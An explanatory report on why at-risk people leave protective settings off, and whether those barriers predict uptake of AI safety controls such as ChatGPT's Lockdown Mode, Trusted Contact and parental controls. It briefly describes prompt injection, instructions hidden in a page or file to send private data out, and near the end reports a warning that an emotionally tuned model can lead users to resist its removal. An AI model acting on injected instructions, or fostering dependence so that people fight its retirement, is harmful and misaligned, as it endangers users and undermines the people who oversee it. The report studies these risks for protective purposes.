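# Why at-risk people leave protective settings off, and whether the same reasons predict the use of AI safety controls

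## At-risk users and the safety controls in AI products

A protective setting is an option in a digital product that lowers some risk to the user while it is on. For example, two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof at login, such as a code or a physical key, in addition to the password. Such settings are especially useful to people such as reporters with confidential sources, women whose former partners know their passwords, and migrants without papers. Security researchers have interviewed many people in these positions, often found that they were not using the available protections, and recorded the reasons.

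Developers of AI chatbots now also offer protections. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, let users prevent their conversations from being used to train new models, and both have introduced age checks. OpenAI also has a mode with fewer functions and several ways to alert a relative or friend. In this report, a safety control is any such setting, alert, restriction or check. Its uptake is the share of its intended users who have it working at a given time, and a barrier is any reason or circumstance that keeps a person from taking it up. Whether the barriers known from security research also predict the uptake of AI safety controls depends on who the at-risk users are and what each control requires of them.

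### Who is at risk, and what they do about it

*SoK*, a 2022 review by Warford, Matthews and colleagues from the University of Maryland and Google, brought scattered studies into one framework. It defines at-risk users as people with risk factors that make them more likely to be digitally attacked, to suffer disproportionate harm from an attack, or both. The researchers chose the term to draw attention to dangers outside the person.

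This review exists in two versions, which report different figures. For the first, Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021) screened 6,428 papers from eight conferences on security, privacy and human-computer interaction, found 127 potentially relevant and analysed 85. For the published version, they screened 6,534, found 139 potentially relevant and analysed 95. The framework changed little. Both versions cover 31 categories of people and identify ten risk factors, though two of the factors changed names ("oppression or stigmatization" became "marginalization") and the published version lists one more barrier.

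The team read 27 papers closely to build a set of codes, then applied the codes to the rest. Two researchers coded samples independently until they agreed well enough to divide the remaining papers between them. Barriers were the hardest to code consistently, taking three rounds to reach an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Risk factors and protective practices scored 0.88 or higher after two rounds.

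The ten risk factors fall into three groups:

- **Societal factors:** a country's laws and politics, marginalization, and social norms. A government may seize phones or cut off a network; in parts of South Asia, families expect women to share their devices.
- **Relationships:** knowing the attacker personally, depending on someone else for care or everyday tasks, and being a way to reach another person at risk. The last of these covers journalists, whom attackers may target to reach a source, and the children of abuse survivors.
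- **Personal circumstances:** prominence, a shortage of money or time, accessibility needs that technology serves badly, and access to a sensitive resource such as patient records.

Most of the at-risk populations had more than one risk factor, and the factors compound. Prominence tends to turn general hostility towards a group into a campaign against one person. Poverty made it harder for abuse survivors to protect their own and their children's digital lives.

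At-risk users' protective practices also fall into three kinds. Social practices include asking relatives or a charity for help, vetting strangers before letting them into a group, and disclosing a secret themselves so that nobody can threaten to reveal it. Distancing includes posting less, deleting accounts or abandoning a device. Technical practices include encrypted messaging, stronger logins, privacy settings and separate accounts. Distancing was common in most of the populations. Strong logins were rare, and only a few of the abuse survivors in one study used 2FA, although their attackers were highly motivated. A person who leaves a setting off may therefore still be protecting herself in another way, with drawbacks that can't be seen from her settings.

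### Three classes of barrier

Warford and colleagues sort the obstacles into competing priorities, lack of knowledge or experience, and broken technology assumptions.

Competing priorities are a person's other needs. People without homes disliked public Wi-Fi but used it to apply for housing and jobs. A human rights activist asked, "Should I spend half a day figuring out digital security, or do work?" Other people took risks to stay part of a community or to care for someone.

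Lack of knowledge affected nearly every population in the review, and it is a bigger problem for at-risk users because they need stronger protection than most people. For instance, undocumented immigrants in the United States often did not know that immigration authorities might ask social media platforms for information about them.

Broken technology assumptions are beliefs built into a product that do not hold for the person using it. The published version lists five: that each device or account has one user, that everyone has adequate technology, that physical and mental capacities are universal, that concepts and values are universal, and that fewer safety options are better for everyone. For example, Sudanese activists could not turn on one platform's 2FA, regardless of their knowledge or motivation, because US sanctions prevented the system from accepting Sudanese phone numbers.

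A shorter, everyday list of reasons for leaving a setting off would be distrust, cost, complexity and fear of the consequences. This list only partly fits the three classes.

Cost, as a reason for leaving protective settings off, covers two different problems. Some people cannot keep up a phone contract and so cannot receive login codes. For them, the obstacle is a mistaken assumption about their access to technology. For others, using the setting would take an afternoon or remove a useful function, so the obstacle is a competing priority. Complexity also covers two problems. Emergency department staff, older adults and refugees did not understand settings that were in theory open to them, and teaching might help there. Teaching will not help a person with memory loss remember a strong password for every account, because the fault is in the design.

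Fear of consequences appears in several of the framework's classes, but none is named after it. Teenagers kept bad online experiences from their parents to avoid awkwardness or an angry reaction, which is classed under competing priorities. Abuse survivors have to consider the abuser's mood, and whether he is in the room, before they change anything. These concerns come under the assumption that fewer options suit everyone, while survivors' forced sharing of devices comes under the assumption that each device has one user.

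The framework has no class for distrust. Distrust appears instead as part of a risk factor, since governments may coerce platforms into bypassing their own security, and as a motive for distancing. People who doubt a company may never look for its privacy switch, because they already write less or stay away. The framework reasonably counts that behaviour as a protective practice, but it doesn't cover distrust of a protection itself. This gap matters more for AI products than it did for 2FA, because a setting that limits what a company does with conversations works only as far as the company honours it.

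A sense of futility is missing too. For *Real-World Security for At-Risk Users*, Warford (2023) interviewed nine entertainment journalists about online harassment and found that they considered almost any response beyond trying to ignore it fruitless. They knew about the danger and were not too busy to deal with it.

### The controls AI developers offer

AI safety controls differ in who has to act before they work and in their default, the state they are in if nobody acts. An opt-in setting is off until someone turns it on, and an opt-out setting is on until someone turns it off. These terms can be confusing for privacy settings because companies speak of "opting out" of training, meaning that the user stops the company from using their data. The protection is off until the user does this, so it is opt-in.

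| Control | Current example in ChatGPT | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy setting | "Improve the model for everyone", turned off | The user | Unprotected: OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts |
| Restricted mode | Lockdown Mode | The user, or an administrator at work | Off |
| Safety alert | Trusted Contact | The user and the chosen contact | Off |
| Linked account | Parental controls | A parent and a teenager | Off |
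| Age check | Age prediction | OpenAI | On |

The privacy setting is a single switch. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and users can turn it off without losing their chat history. Claude has a similar switch. New users see the choice when they sign up, with training already selected, as Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported. Turning it off keeps new chats out of future training but does not remove old ones from models that Anthropic has already trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

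A restricted mode switches off functions to give attackers fewer ways in. Apple offered one for its devices, called Lockdown Mode, before OpenAI added a mode of the same name to ChatGPT. OpenAI's version limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and to other services. This makes prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file, less likely to send private data to an outsider. OpenAI released the mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as meant for a small group of highly security-conscious users and "not necessary for most users".

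A safety alert is a message the developer sends to a parent, a chosen contact or an authority when a conversation suggests serious danger. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, lets an adult user name one person for OpenAI to notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), trained staff check each case before an alert goes out, and the alert includes no part of the conversation.

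Linking a teenager's account to a parent's lets the parent manage some settings and receive alerts. Either can send the invitation, and either can end the link. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts to the parent are on by default once the accounts are linked, so the default has no effect for a teenager whose account is not linked.

Regulators use the term "age assurance" for any way of establishing a user's age, whether by asking for it, predicting it from behaviour, or verifying it with a document or a face scan. ChatGPT predicts age from signals such as the topics a person discusses and the hours of use, and automatically turns on teen protections when it predicts that a user may be under 18. Adults wrongly flagged as under 18 can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Anthropic added limited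 identity checks to Claude in April 2026, and Biometric Update's *Update on identity age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reported complaints when the company widened them.

Who controls a setting can depend on the type of account. In a linked teen account, the parent decides whether OpenAI may train on the teenager's chats, and training is on by default. In a business account, nobody has to decide, because OpenAI does not train on that content by default. Controls that sound alike may also cover different dangers. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, turning on Lockdown Mode does not change the training setting. Advanced Account Security, an opt-in package of stricter login rules that OpenAI released in April 2026, automatically excludes a user's chats from training. A journalist who turns on only Lockdown Mode may wrongly believe that her drafts are excluded from training.

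### Who is at risk when the product is a chatbot

Minors are the most obvious at-risk group, and the security research already included them. Their understanding of risk is still developing, and they depend on adults, who may control the safety settings. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users it knows or estimates to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT. The rules for that version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), prohibit the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

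People in crisis, and people who have come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, fit the older framework less well. Warford and colleagues use "attacker" broadly, for anyone who causes a digital-safety problem, whether or not they mean to. But a man who talks to a chatbot about suicide every night may have no attacker even in that sense. The danger comes from his own state and from how the product responds to it. To include him, the definition of an at-risk user has to cover any harm through digital technology, not only attacks. An opt-in control such as Trusted Contact also requires him to name a contact, and the contact to accept, before he needs it. Trusted Contact responds to talk of self-harm, so dependence without such talk does not trigger it.

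Another at-risk group is people whose chats someone could use against them. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) lists journalists, elected officials, political dissidents and researchers as examples, and notes that an account can gather sensitive personal and professional details over time. Security research suggests adding people with less public lives. An abuse survivor's questions about shelters and custody would endanger her if her partner read them, and a stronger login does little against a partner who can demand the unlocked phone. An undocumented migrant who asks a chatbot about immigration law leaves a written record with a company, much as earlier migrants did with social media platforms.

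The groups overlap. A gay teenager in distress may belong to all of them, and he may be hiding things from the parent who would receive the alert.

### Do the barriers carry over?

There is good reason to expect that many at-risk users will leave AI safety controls off. Like older protective settings, several of these controls are menu options that are described as meant for a minority and that remove something useful in return for safety. An activist who would not spend half a day on digital security has no obvious reason to give up live web access for it.

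AI safety controls also differ from 2FA. With 2FA, the company and the user defend the account against the same outsider, while a training setting restricts the company itself. Linked accounts and Trusted Contact need a second person's consent, so a barrier for either person is enough to keep them off. Age prediction has no setting to leave off, so a user who objects has to avoid the check, contest it or accept the result.

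The older evidence also has limits as a basis for prediction. Nearly all the papers that Warford and colleagues analysed date from 2016 to 2020, before today's chatbots, and they are weighted heavily towards the United States. They show that a barrier exists in some population, but not how many people it stops or which barrier would matter most if the others were gone. OpenAI published no uptake figures when it announced Lockdown Mode, Trusted Contact and Advanced Account Security, so it would be a mistake to assume that few people use them.

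## How uptake is measured and what it means to predict it

Taking up a protective setting is rarely a single decision. A person has to know that the setting exists, want it, get through the set-up and then leave it on, and some people drop out at each step. Uptake is therefore the product of four shares:

*uptake = aware × wants it × completes set-up × keeps it on*

Each share is a percentage of the people who passed the previous step, so the share who want a setting includes only people who know about it.

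### The four stages in an invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would be safer with a chatbot's restricted mode. Four hundred of them know about the mode, half of those want it, 60% of those who want it complete the set-up, and 90% of those leave it on. That gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108, so only 108 people have the protection, even though at least 40% of the people who reach each step get past it.

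| Change to the invented example | Calculation | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 10.8% |
| Twice as many people know about the mode | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 21.6% |
| Everyone who wants it completes the set-up | 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 | 18% |
| Nobody turns it off again | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 | 12% |
| It starts on, and 90% leave it on | 0.9 | 90% |
| It starts on, and 60% leave it on | 0.6 | 60% |

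Doubling awareness doubles uptake only if newly informed people are as likely to want the mode as those who already knew about it. They may not be, because the keenest people tend to find a setting by themselves. If only a quarter of the 400 newly informed people wanted it, uptake would reach 16.2%. Even if all 1,000 people knew about the mode and nothing else changed, uptake would be only 27%.

Turning the mode on by default has a much larger effect, because nobody has to know about it, want it or set it up. Uptake then depends only on the share of people who leave it on. That share would probably be lower than 90%, since the 90% figure describes people who chose the mode, and others would have less patience with the functions it removes. But even if only 60% left it on, uptake would still be more than five times as high as in the opt-in version.

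The formula describes people who have to turn on a protection themselves. Some people have it turned on for them. For example, an administrator may turn on Lockdown Mode for a whole newsroom, or a daughter may set up 2FA on her father's phone.

### How the denominator changes the figure

In another invented case, a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 100,000 are at high risk. Altogether, 60,000 users have tried its restricted mode and 50,000 of them still have it on, including 20,000 high-risk users. The developer could truthfully announce that 0.5% of users have the mode on, that 20% of high-risk users do, or that 83% of the people who tried it kept it on.

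Only the 20% measures uptake among the people the mode is for. A developer usually can't calculate that figure, because its records don't show who is hiding from a former partner, and asking would create a new danger. OpenAI itself calls the mode unnecessary for most users, so it could reach the right people with a tiny share of all users, and the 0.5% doesn't necessarily mean it has failed. The 83% covers only the last stage. Meta publicised a similar figure for Instagram's Take a Break reminders, which very few teenagers had turned on.

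### Models that link barriers to behaviour

*The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews research from psychology, economics and computer science on why people ignore security advice, and identifies three barriers: awareness, motivation and ability. People may not know about a threat or its remedy. They may know but be unwilling to act, for instance because the remedy takes too much time or makes them look paranoid to their friends. Or they may be willing but unable to use the remedy correctly.

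These barriers match the stages well. Lack of awareness stops people at the first stage and lack of motivation at the second. Lack of ability stops them during set-up and, for tools that need regular attention, during continued use. Warford and colleagues' review instead sorts barriers into three classes by where they come from, so one class can stop people at several stages.

Das and colleagues noted that few attempts to raise uptake had tackled all three barriers at once, and they expected combined efforts to work better. The invented example supports this, since even a flawless set-up raises uptake only to 18% if most people have never heard of the mode.

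The framework mainly concerns outside attackers and people the user knows, and it often assumes that users can trust the company providing the service. Das and colleagues thought that regulation might be needed more than changes in users' behaviour to protect users from the company itself. They mostly set this area aside, and it includes the switch that stops a chatbot developer from training on a user's chats.

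Buckmann, Nold and colleagues (2025), in *More than Usability*, applied the framework to interviews with 47 people in Germany. They deliberately recruited a varied group: 20 had a chronic illness or disability, 16 were 60 or older, and 23 had low incomes. The three barriers held up, and the researchers added seven factors that influence them:

- **Awareness:** experience of an attack, people's own research, organisations such as banks and senior citizens' groups, and general concerns about data.
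- **Motivation:** enthusiasm for technology, and views about who is responsible for security.
- **Ability:** access to resources, meaning money, time, mental energy and people to ask.

Buckmann and colleagues also found four barriers that affect all three: poor communication, fear and limited trust, limited digital skills, and limited social support. Several participants avoided password managers or cloud backups because they did not trust them. The revision therefore includes distrust of a protection, which Warford and colleagues' framework does not. Buckmann and colleagues call the general pattern "differential access", meaning that access to protection depends on a person's social position and resources, so even an easy-to-use tool may be out of reach.

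The most useful addition for prediction is that awareness, motivation and ability affect one another. A person who thinks protection is futile is less likely to want it or to learn how to use it. Multiplying the shares in the stage formula is still correct, but changing one share can change the others. For example, a frightening campaign could raise awareness but also drive people away from the subject. One participant said media reports made her "want to delete everything". Interviews with 47 people can't establish how large such effects are.

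### Intention is easier to predict than behaviour

Protection motivation theory is older and covers the second stage, wanting the protection, in more detail. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed it in 1975 to explain how people respond to health warnings. In *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (2024), Balla and Hagger describe its two central judgements.

The first is an appraisal of the threat. A reporter considering a restricted mode would ask how serious a leak would be, how likely it is to happen to her, and what she gains by leaving the mode off. The second is an appraisal of her ability to cope. She would ask whether the mode works (response efficacy), whether she can manage it (self-efficacy), and how much time or functionality she would lose by using it (response cost). Together, these beliefs produce protection motivation, in effect an intention, which is supposed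 to lead to behaviour. She may instead deal with her fear by avoiding the subject, which makes her feel better but leaves her sources exposed.

Rogers first expected the effects of severity, likelihood and response efficacy to multiply. The evidence did not support this, and in 1983 he switched to adding the factors within each appraisal, as Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues recount in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research* (2024). The stage formula can still use multiplication because it only counts how many people remain after each step and does not describe how one person weighs her reasons.

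Two meta-analyses of health studies, both from 2000, found moderate support for the theory. In Balla and Hagger's summary, severity and vulnerability had small correlations with intention and behaviour, while response efficacy, self-efficacy and response cost had medium ones. By convention, a small correlation is around 0.1 and a medium one around 0.3. Two measures with a correlation of 0.3 share only 9% of their variation (0.3 squared).

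Models of this kind explain more of the variation in people's intentions than in their behaviour. In pooled health research, the theory of planned behaviour, a closely related model, explained an average of 59% of the variation in intention and 35% of the variation in behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Health Action Process Approach* describes the link between intention and behaviour as modest, with many people failing to carry out their intentions.

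*A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 92 studies. Three of the theory's five predictors of intention had support, perceived vulnerability had mixed support, and response cost had none. Response efficacy and self-efficacy had the largest average effects on security behaviour. A larger meta-analysis of 383 studies, *Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023), also found that beliefs about coping predict motivation better than beliefs about the threat do, and found no effect of response cost as researchers had measured it.

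The result for cost is odd, because people often give inconvenience as their reason for not using a protection. One possible explanation is that saying "I intend to use 2FA" in a questionnaire takes no effort. The effort comes during set-up and at every login, which studies of intentions don't measure. If so, these meta-analyses are weak evidence that cost isn't a barrier to uptake.

Mou and colleagues also found that the theory's relationships were generally stronger in personal settings than at work, but that intentions led to behaviour most reliably in workplaces and where people had to comply with rules. At-risk users mostly decide alone and voluntarily, so their beliefs may predict their intentions fairly well, but their intentions may predict their actions less well. However, the differences between settings can be slight. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory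 and Information Security Behaviour* (Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg, 2015) pooled 28 surveys and found correlations only 0.03 to 0.08 higher for voluntary behaviour, specific behaviour and threats to the person.

In *Self-Efficacy and Security Behavior*, Borgert, Jansen and colleagues (2024) found 173 different measures of self-efficacy in 174 studies, so two studies that report an effect of "self-efficacy" may not have measured the same thing.

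Researchers also disagree about whether they need to measure behaviour. Boss and colleagues argued in 2015 that security studies using the theory should measure it. Siponen and colleagues reply that a study may reasonably examine one part of a theory at a time. That is a fair defence of research on intentions, but uptake is a behaviour, so a study that measures only intentions can't predict it without evidence about the steps between intention and behaviour.

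### What people adopt and what they give up

*Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* comes closer to measuring behaviour. It surveyed 902 US adults in August 2019 about 30 practices that experts recommend, from 2FA to checking bank statements. Each participant answered questions about ten of the practices, which gave roughly 300 answers per practice. Participants could say that they had never heard of a practice, had rejected it, were considering it, had abandoned it, followed it with exceptions, or always followed it.

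The researchers scored full adoption as 2, partial adoption as 1 and no adoption as 0. Security practices scored 0.43 higher than privacy practices and 0.62 higher than protections against identity theft. Tools that need repeated attention, such as 2FA and password managers, scored 0.53 lower than tools that run in the background after set-up, and 0.64 lower than practices that rely on people's own care, such as not clicking on links from strangers. The researchers had expected the practices that rely on care to do worst.

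Differences between people were much smaller. Victims of identity theft scored 0.16 higher than others, and people with a background in both computing and security scored 0.15 higher than people with neither. Men scored 0.08 higher than women, and people with a bachelor's degree scored 0.05 higher than those without one. Participants with household incomes under $50,000 adopted more privacy practices than those with incomes over $100,000, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that poverty lowers uptake. Most of the privacy practices were free or had free versions.

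Few people abandoned a practice once they had it. Among 5,859 answers from people who had ever adopted one, 534, or 9%, reported giving it up. These were too few for the researchers' statistical model of abandonment to work, but participants also explained themselves in writing:

| Reason for abandoning a practice | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer needed | 68 | 20% |
| The risk seemed to have fallen | 50 | 14% |
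| Impractical | 41 | 12% |
| Interfered with normal use | 23 | 7% |
| Own judgement seemed good enough | 21 | 6% |
| Found a substitute | 21 | 6% |

People use a credit freeze to stop a thief from borrowing in their name. In 14 of the 15 explanations for lifting one, the reason was that people thought the risk had fallen, but data exposed in a breach may remain exposed for years. Some people also reverse a default. One participant had automatic updates on "because that was the default setting" and later preferred to choose which updates to install.

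The answers about 2FA show that measured uptake depends on who counts as a user. Sixty-eight people used it with exceptions, most often limiting it to financial or other sensitive accounts. The survey question "Do you use 2FA?" would count them as users, but a study of whether their email is secure might not.

Participants may have exaggerated their good habits. They were younger and better educated than the US population, and the researchers did not select them for being at risk. Only people who had abandoned a practice or followed it with exceptions were asked for reasons, so their answers do not explain why 54.5% had never frozen their credit and did not expect to. The results are most useful as evidence about the last stage for ordinary users. A person whose stalker reads her messages may keep a setting on longer than they would, or may have to turn it off when he notices it.

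### Four tests of a prediction

The claim that a barrier "predicts" uptake can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

The easiest test to pass is predicting the level of uptake, meaning whether opt-in uptake is low. Das and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 10% of Google account holders had 2FA in early 2018, and that 12% of US internet users had a password manager. People tend to keep a product's default settings and put off changes they mean to make. Prabhu (2025), in *Managing Risks and Perceptions in Everyday Organisational Cybersecurity*, surveyed 490 UK employees, who reported taking risks through inaction, such as reusing passwords, more often than through risky actions.

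Low uptake is therefore likely with or without any particular barrier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that uptake would be low in 95% of cases where distrust keeps people away and in 90% of cases where it does not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that distrust was keeping people away should raise that estimate to only about 51% after learning that uptake was low. We also cannot tell from a low figure where people drop out. Shares of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 also multiply to 10.8%, but then most people know about the setting and do not want it, so an awareness campaign would be nearly useless. High uptake would be more informative, because it would count against the prediction.

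One test is whether controls with more barriers get less use. Comparing opt-in controls with each other partly removes the effect of general inertia, which applies to all of them. In the 902-person survey, for example, adoption was lower for tools that need repeated attention. But its researchers guessed wrongly about which practices would do worst, so anyone applying this test should rank the controls before seeing the figures. Simply counting barriers can also mislead, because one that prevents use entirely, such as a login system that rejects a country's phone numbers, outweighs several small ones. Differences in the controls' publicity, age and intended audience could also affect use.

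At the level of the person, a barrier predicts uptake if, among people who face the same control, those who report the barrier adopt the control less. Knowing how common a barrier is doesn't establish this. In CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! 5-Year Behavioral Trends Report* (2026), the share of people who see cost as a major barrier to security rose from 43% in 2021 to 53%, but that rise alone does not show that those people protect themselves less. Most studies of protection motivation theory do compare people, but they often measure intentions rather than behavior. Whether people use a control can also affect which barriers they report. Someone who never tried a setting may call it complicated to excuse not using it, and someone who uses it every day may complain most about the burden because she knows it best.

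**Intervention studies** test whether removing the barrier raises uptake. The best version randomly assigns people to an easier set-up or the usual one, then checks the product's records. The outcome has to be uptake. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, reports a fairly large average benefit from training (0.75 standard deviations), but 48 of its underlying studies measured intentions, knowledge or attitudes, while 33 measured behaviour, some of them through self-reports.

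Even a good experiment on uptake can be misread. If almost nobody knows about a setting, simplifying its set-up will hardly change uptake, even if the old set-up would have stopped many people. Turning a setting on by default removes the need for awareness, motivation and set-up all at once, so a large rise in uptake would show that these steps had been holding people back, but not which one mattered.

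## Not knowing about a setting, or not seeing a need for it

In the invented example of a restricted mode, 200 people knew about the mode but did not want it, and their reasons could be very different. One reporter might think that nobody would bother to attack her. Another might expect an attack but need live web access for her job. An article about hacked reporters could change the first reporter's mind, but the second would learn nothing new from it.

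People may leave a protective setting off because they don't know about the danger, don't know about the setting, or know about both but are unwilling to turn it on. Information could help the first two groups, but it would help the third much less because they already have it.

### What security research found

Undocumented immigrants in the United States often limit contact with the authorities, avoid lingering in parks and supermarkets, and sometimes avoid driving, according to *Undocumented immigrants' privacy at risk online, on phones* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2018). But *Keeping a Low Profile?* (Guberek, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), an interview study of undocumented Latinx immigrants, found that this caution did not extend to what they did online.

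These undocumented immigrants knew that they could be deported, but many overlooked that it could happen through social media platforms, the route the 2022 review described. Being "unaware of the risk" often means knowing the danger well but missing one of the ways it could arise. Learning about that route might still not change much, since Guberek and colleagues found that needs and benefits, rather than perceptions of risk, shaped their participants' use of technology.

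Ignorance of a protection is harder to identify, because from the outside it looks the same as lack of interest. In the studies that Warford and colleagues reviewed, journalists had limited awareness of the benefits of 2FA. The only people found using tools that disguise web traffic, such as Tor or a virtual private network, were some activists and journalists. Warford and colleagues suggested that other groups may not have heard of these tools, may not have found them useful for their own problems, or may never have been asked about them by researchers.

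The review also covers many people who knew the risk and accepted it. Low-income New Yorkers used apps to get cheaper food although they suspected the apps were insecure. Some older adults accepted surveillance in their homes so they could keep living independently. LGBTQ+ parents posted about their families despite the risk, partly to reassure others that they were not alone. All of them gave up some safety for something they valued more, and would presumably have chosen protection if they could have had both.

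### Parents who don't know, and parents who do

With linked accounts, both the parent and the teenager have to see the need. *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, while 51% of the parents thought their teenager did, 18% thought not, and about three in ten were unsure.

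The 13-point gap means that, if every parent who answered "yes" was right, about 13% of families had a teenager who used chatbots and a parent who did not know it. These teenagers are about a fifth of those who used chatbots (13 ÷ 64). The true share is higher if some of those parents were wrong.

A parent who knows their child uses a chatbot may still not know what the child uses it for. Only 18% of the US parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, but many parents probably have a child who uses AI in a way they would object to.

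Waiting for a child to report a problem is unreliable. Among the children who had used chatbots, 17% had seen something they felt was wrong or not meant for their age, and 53% of those had not told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

Common Sense Media found that 44% of children had never talked with a parent or guardian about using AI safely. Among children who used AI every day, the figure was 34%. In the Pew survey, about four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots at all. Parents in higher-income households were more likely to have had this conversation than those in households earning under $30,000 (56% against 43%).

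Something other than a lack of worry seems to keep many British parents from setting rules for AI. *Smart tech, safe choices* (UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026) reports November 2025 surveys of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17 and 2,000 parents and carers. Of the parents, 52% worried that their child would rely heavily on AI for emotional support or personal issues, but only 19% had set any rules for using AI at home, so at least 33% of all the parents (52 minus 19) were worried and had no rules. Most felt confident about talking to their child (72%), but only 13% knew where to go for advice if they were worried about the child's use of AI.

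If parents did need help, 43% would use a search engine and 34% would ask their child. Asking the child makes some sense, since 52% of the children thought they knew more about AI than their parents. But children may not want to mention a parental control that restricts them.

Young people can also be unaware of protections that already exist. An 18-year-old girl quoted by the UK Safer Internet Centre wished for an AI tool for children that would alert an emergency contact if it flagged anything dangerous. She probably said this in late 2025, a couple of months after ChatGPT became able to alert parents whose accounts were linked to their teenager's.

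The number of children involved keeps these gaps important. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children and their parents in August and September 2026 and published the results in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The headline figure is 81% of children in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) adds that 53% of them used chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. (The two outlets disagree about whether the 81% covers children from the age of 8 or from 11.)

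The 9% figure may understate personal use, since a child who asks AI for advice about a friend may not think of that as company. The UK Safer Internet Centre's survey let children choose from a longer list. It found that 12% used AI for friendship or companionship, 17% for advice on personal issues, and 14% to talk about things they felt unable to discuss with anyone else.

Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on the same day. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers harm that develops over many exchanges, even if no single exchange contains anything prohibited. A parent who looked at a few messages could find nothing wrong. The child might not notice the harm either, because every reply is friendly.

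### When the safeguard looks like the harm

A reporter with spyware on her phone wants it gone. She may find the remedy tiresome, but she agrees with its designers about the threat. But someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for comfort may see it as the only thing that helps, while its developer sees a risk of emotional dependence.

OpenAI faced this disagreement in 2025. In August it replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had grown used to, with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after protests. On 2 September it announced that it could route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Users noticed the switching later that month, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might change models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional.

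Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reports that the system decided message by message whether to switch models, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked. Tibor Blaho, who reverse-engineers AI products, found that talk of depression, sadness or loneliness triggered the switch. Adults complained that OpenAI was treating them like children.

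The largest study of the protest is by Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, who collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 5,746 (21%) opposed interventions in the model's behaviour. This category includes routing along with safety mechanisms, other restrictions and changes to the system's configuration. Wu also coded the reasons given in the same posts, with up to two reasons per post:

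| Reason for wanting GPT-4o or opposing the change | Share of the 5,746 posts |
|---|---|
| No adequate replacement | 39% |
| GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies | 30% |
| Public value and social ethics | 19% |
| Users' rights | 15% |
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 12% |
| Personal support and shared history | 2% |

In these figures, complaints that the substitute was worse were much more common than appeals to a relationship, which doesn't fit the simple story of attached users defending a companion. However, the two categories are hard to separate, because a person who misses how GPT-4o talked may also be describing an attachment.

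The data also have serious limits. Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to code the posts, and has so far checked only its coding of reasons, not demands, against other coders. The average account wrote about ten of the posts, and everyone in the sample had chosen to use a campaign hashtag. The study can't show how many ChatGPT users disliked the routing, or whether the people who objected were the ones it was meant to protect.

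Attachment was more visible in the first protest, before the routing dispute. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. Many posts also objected to the loss of choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai concluded that forcing the change on users helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights, although a study of posts can only show that the two occurred together.

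The protesters called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests that description with a clinical assessment of several GPT generations and finds that empathy did not change. The paper also recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its removal, which would make the protest itself a sign of danger. Many protesters resented this kind of argument. Wu counted 3,563 posts that objected to stigmatising portrayals, such as descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

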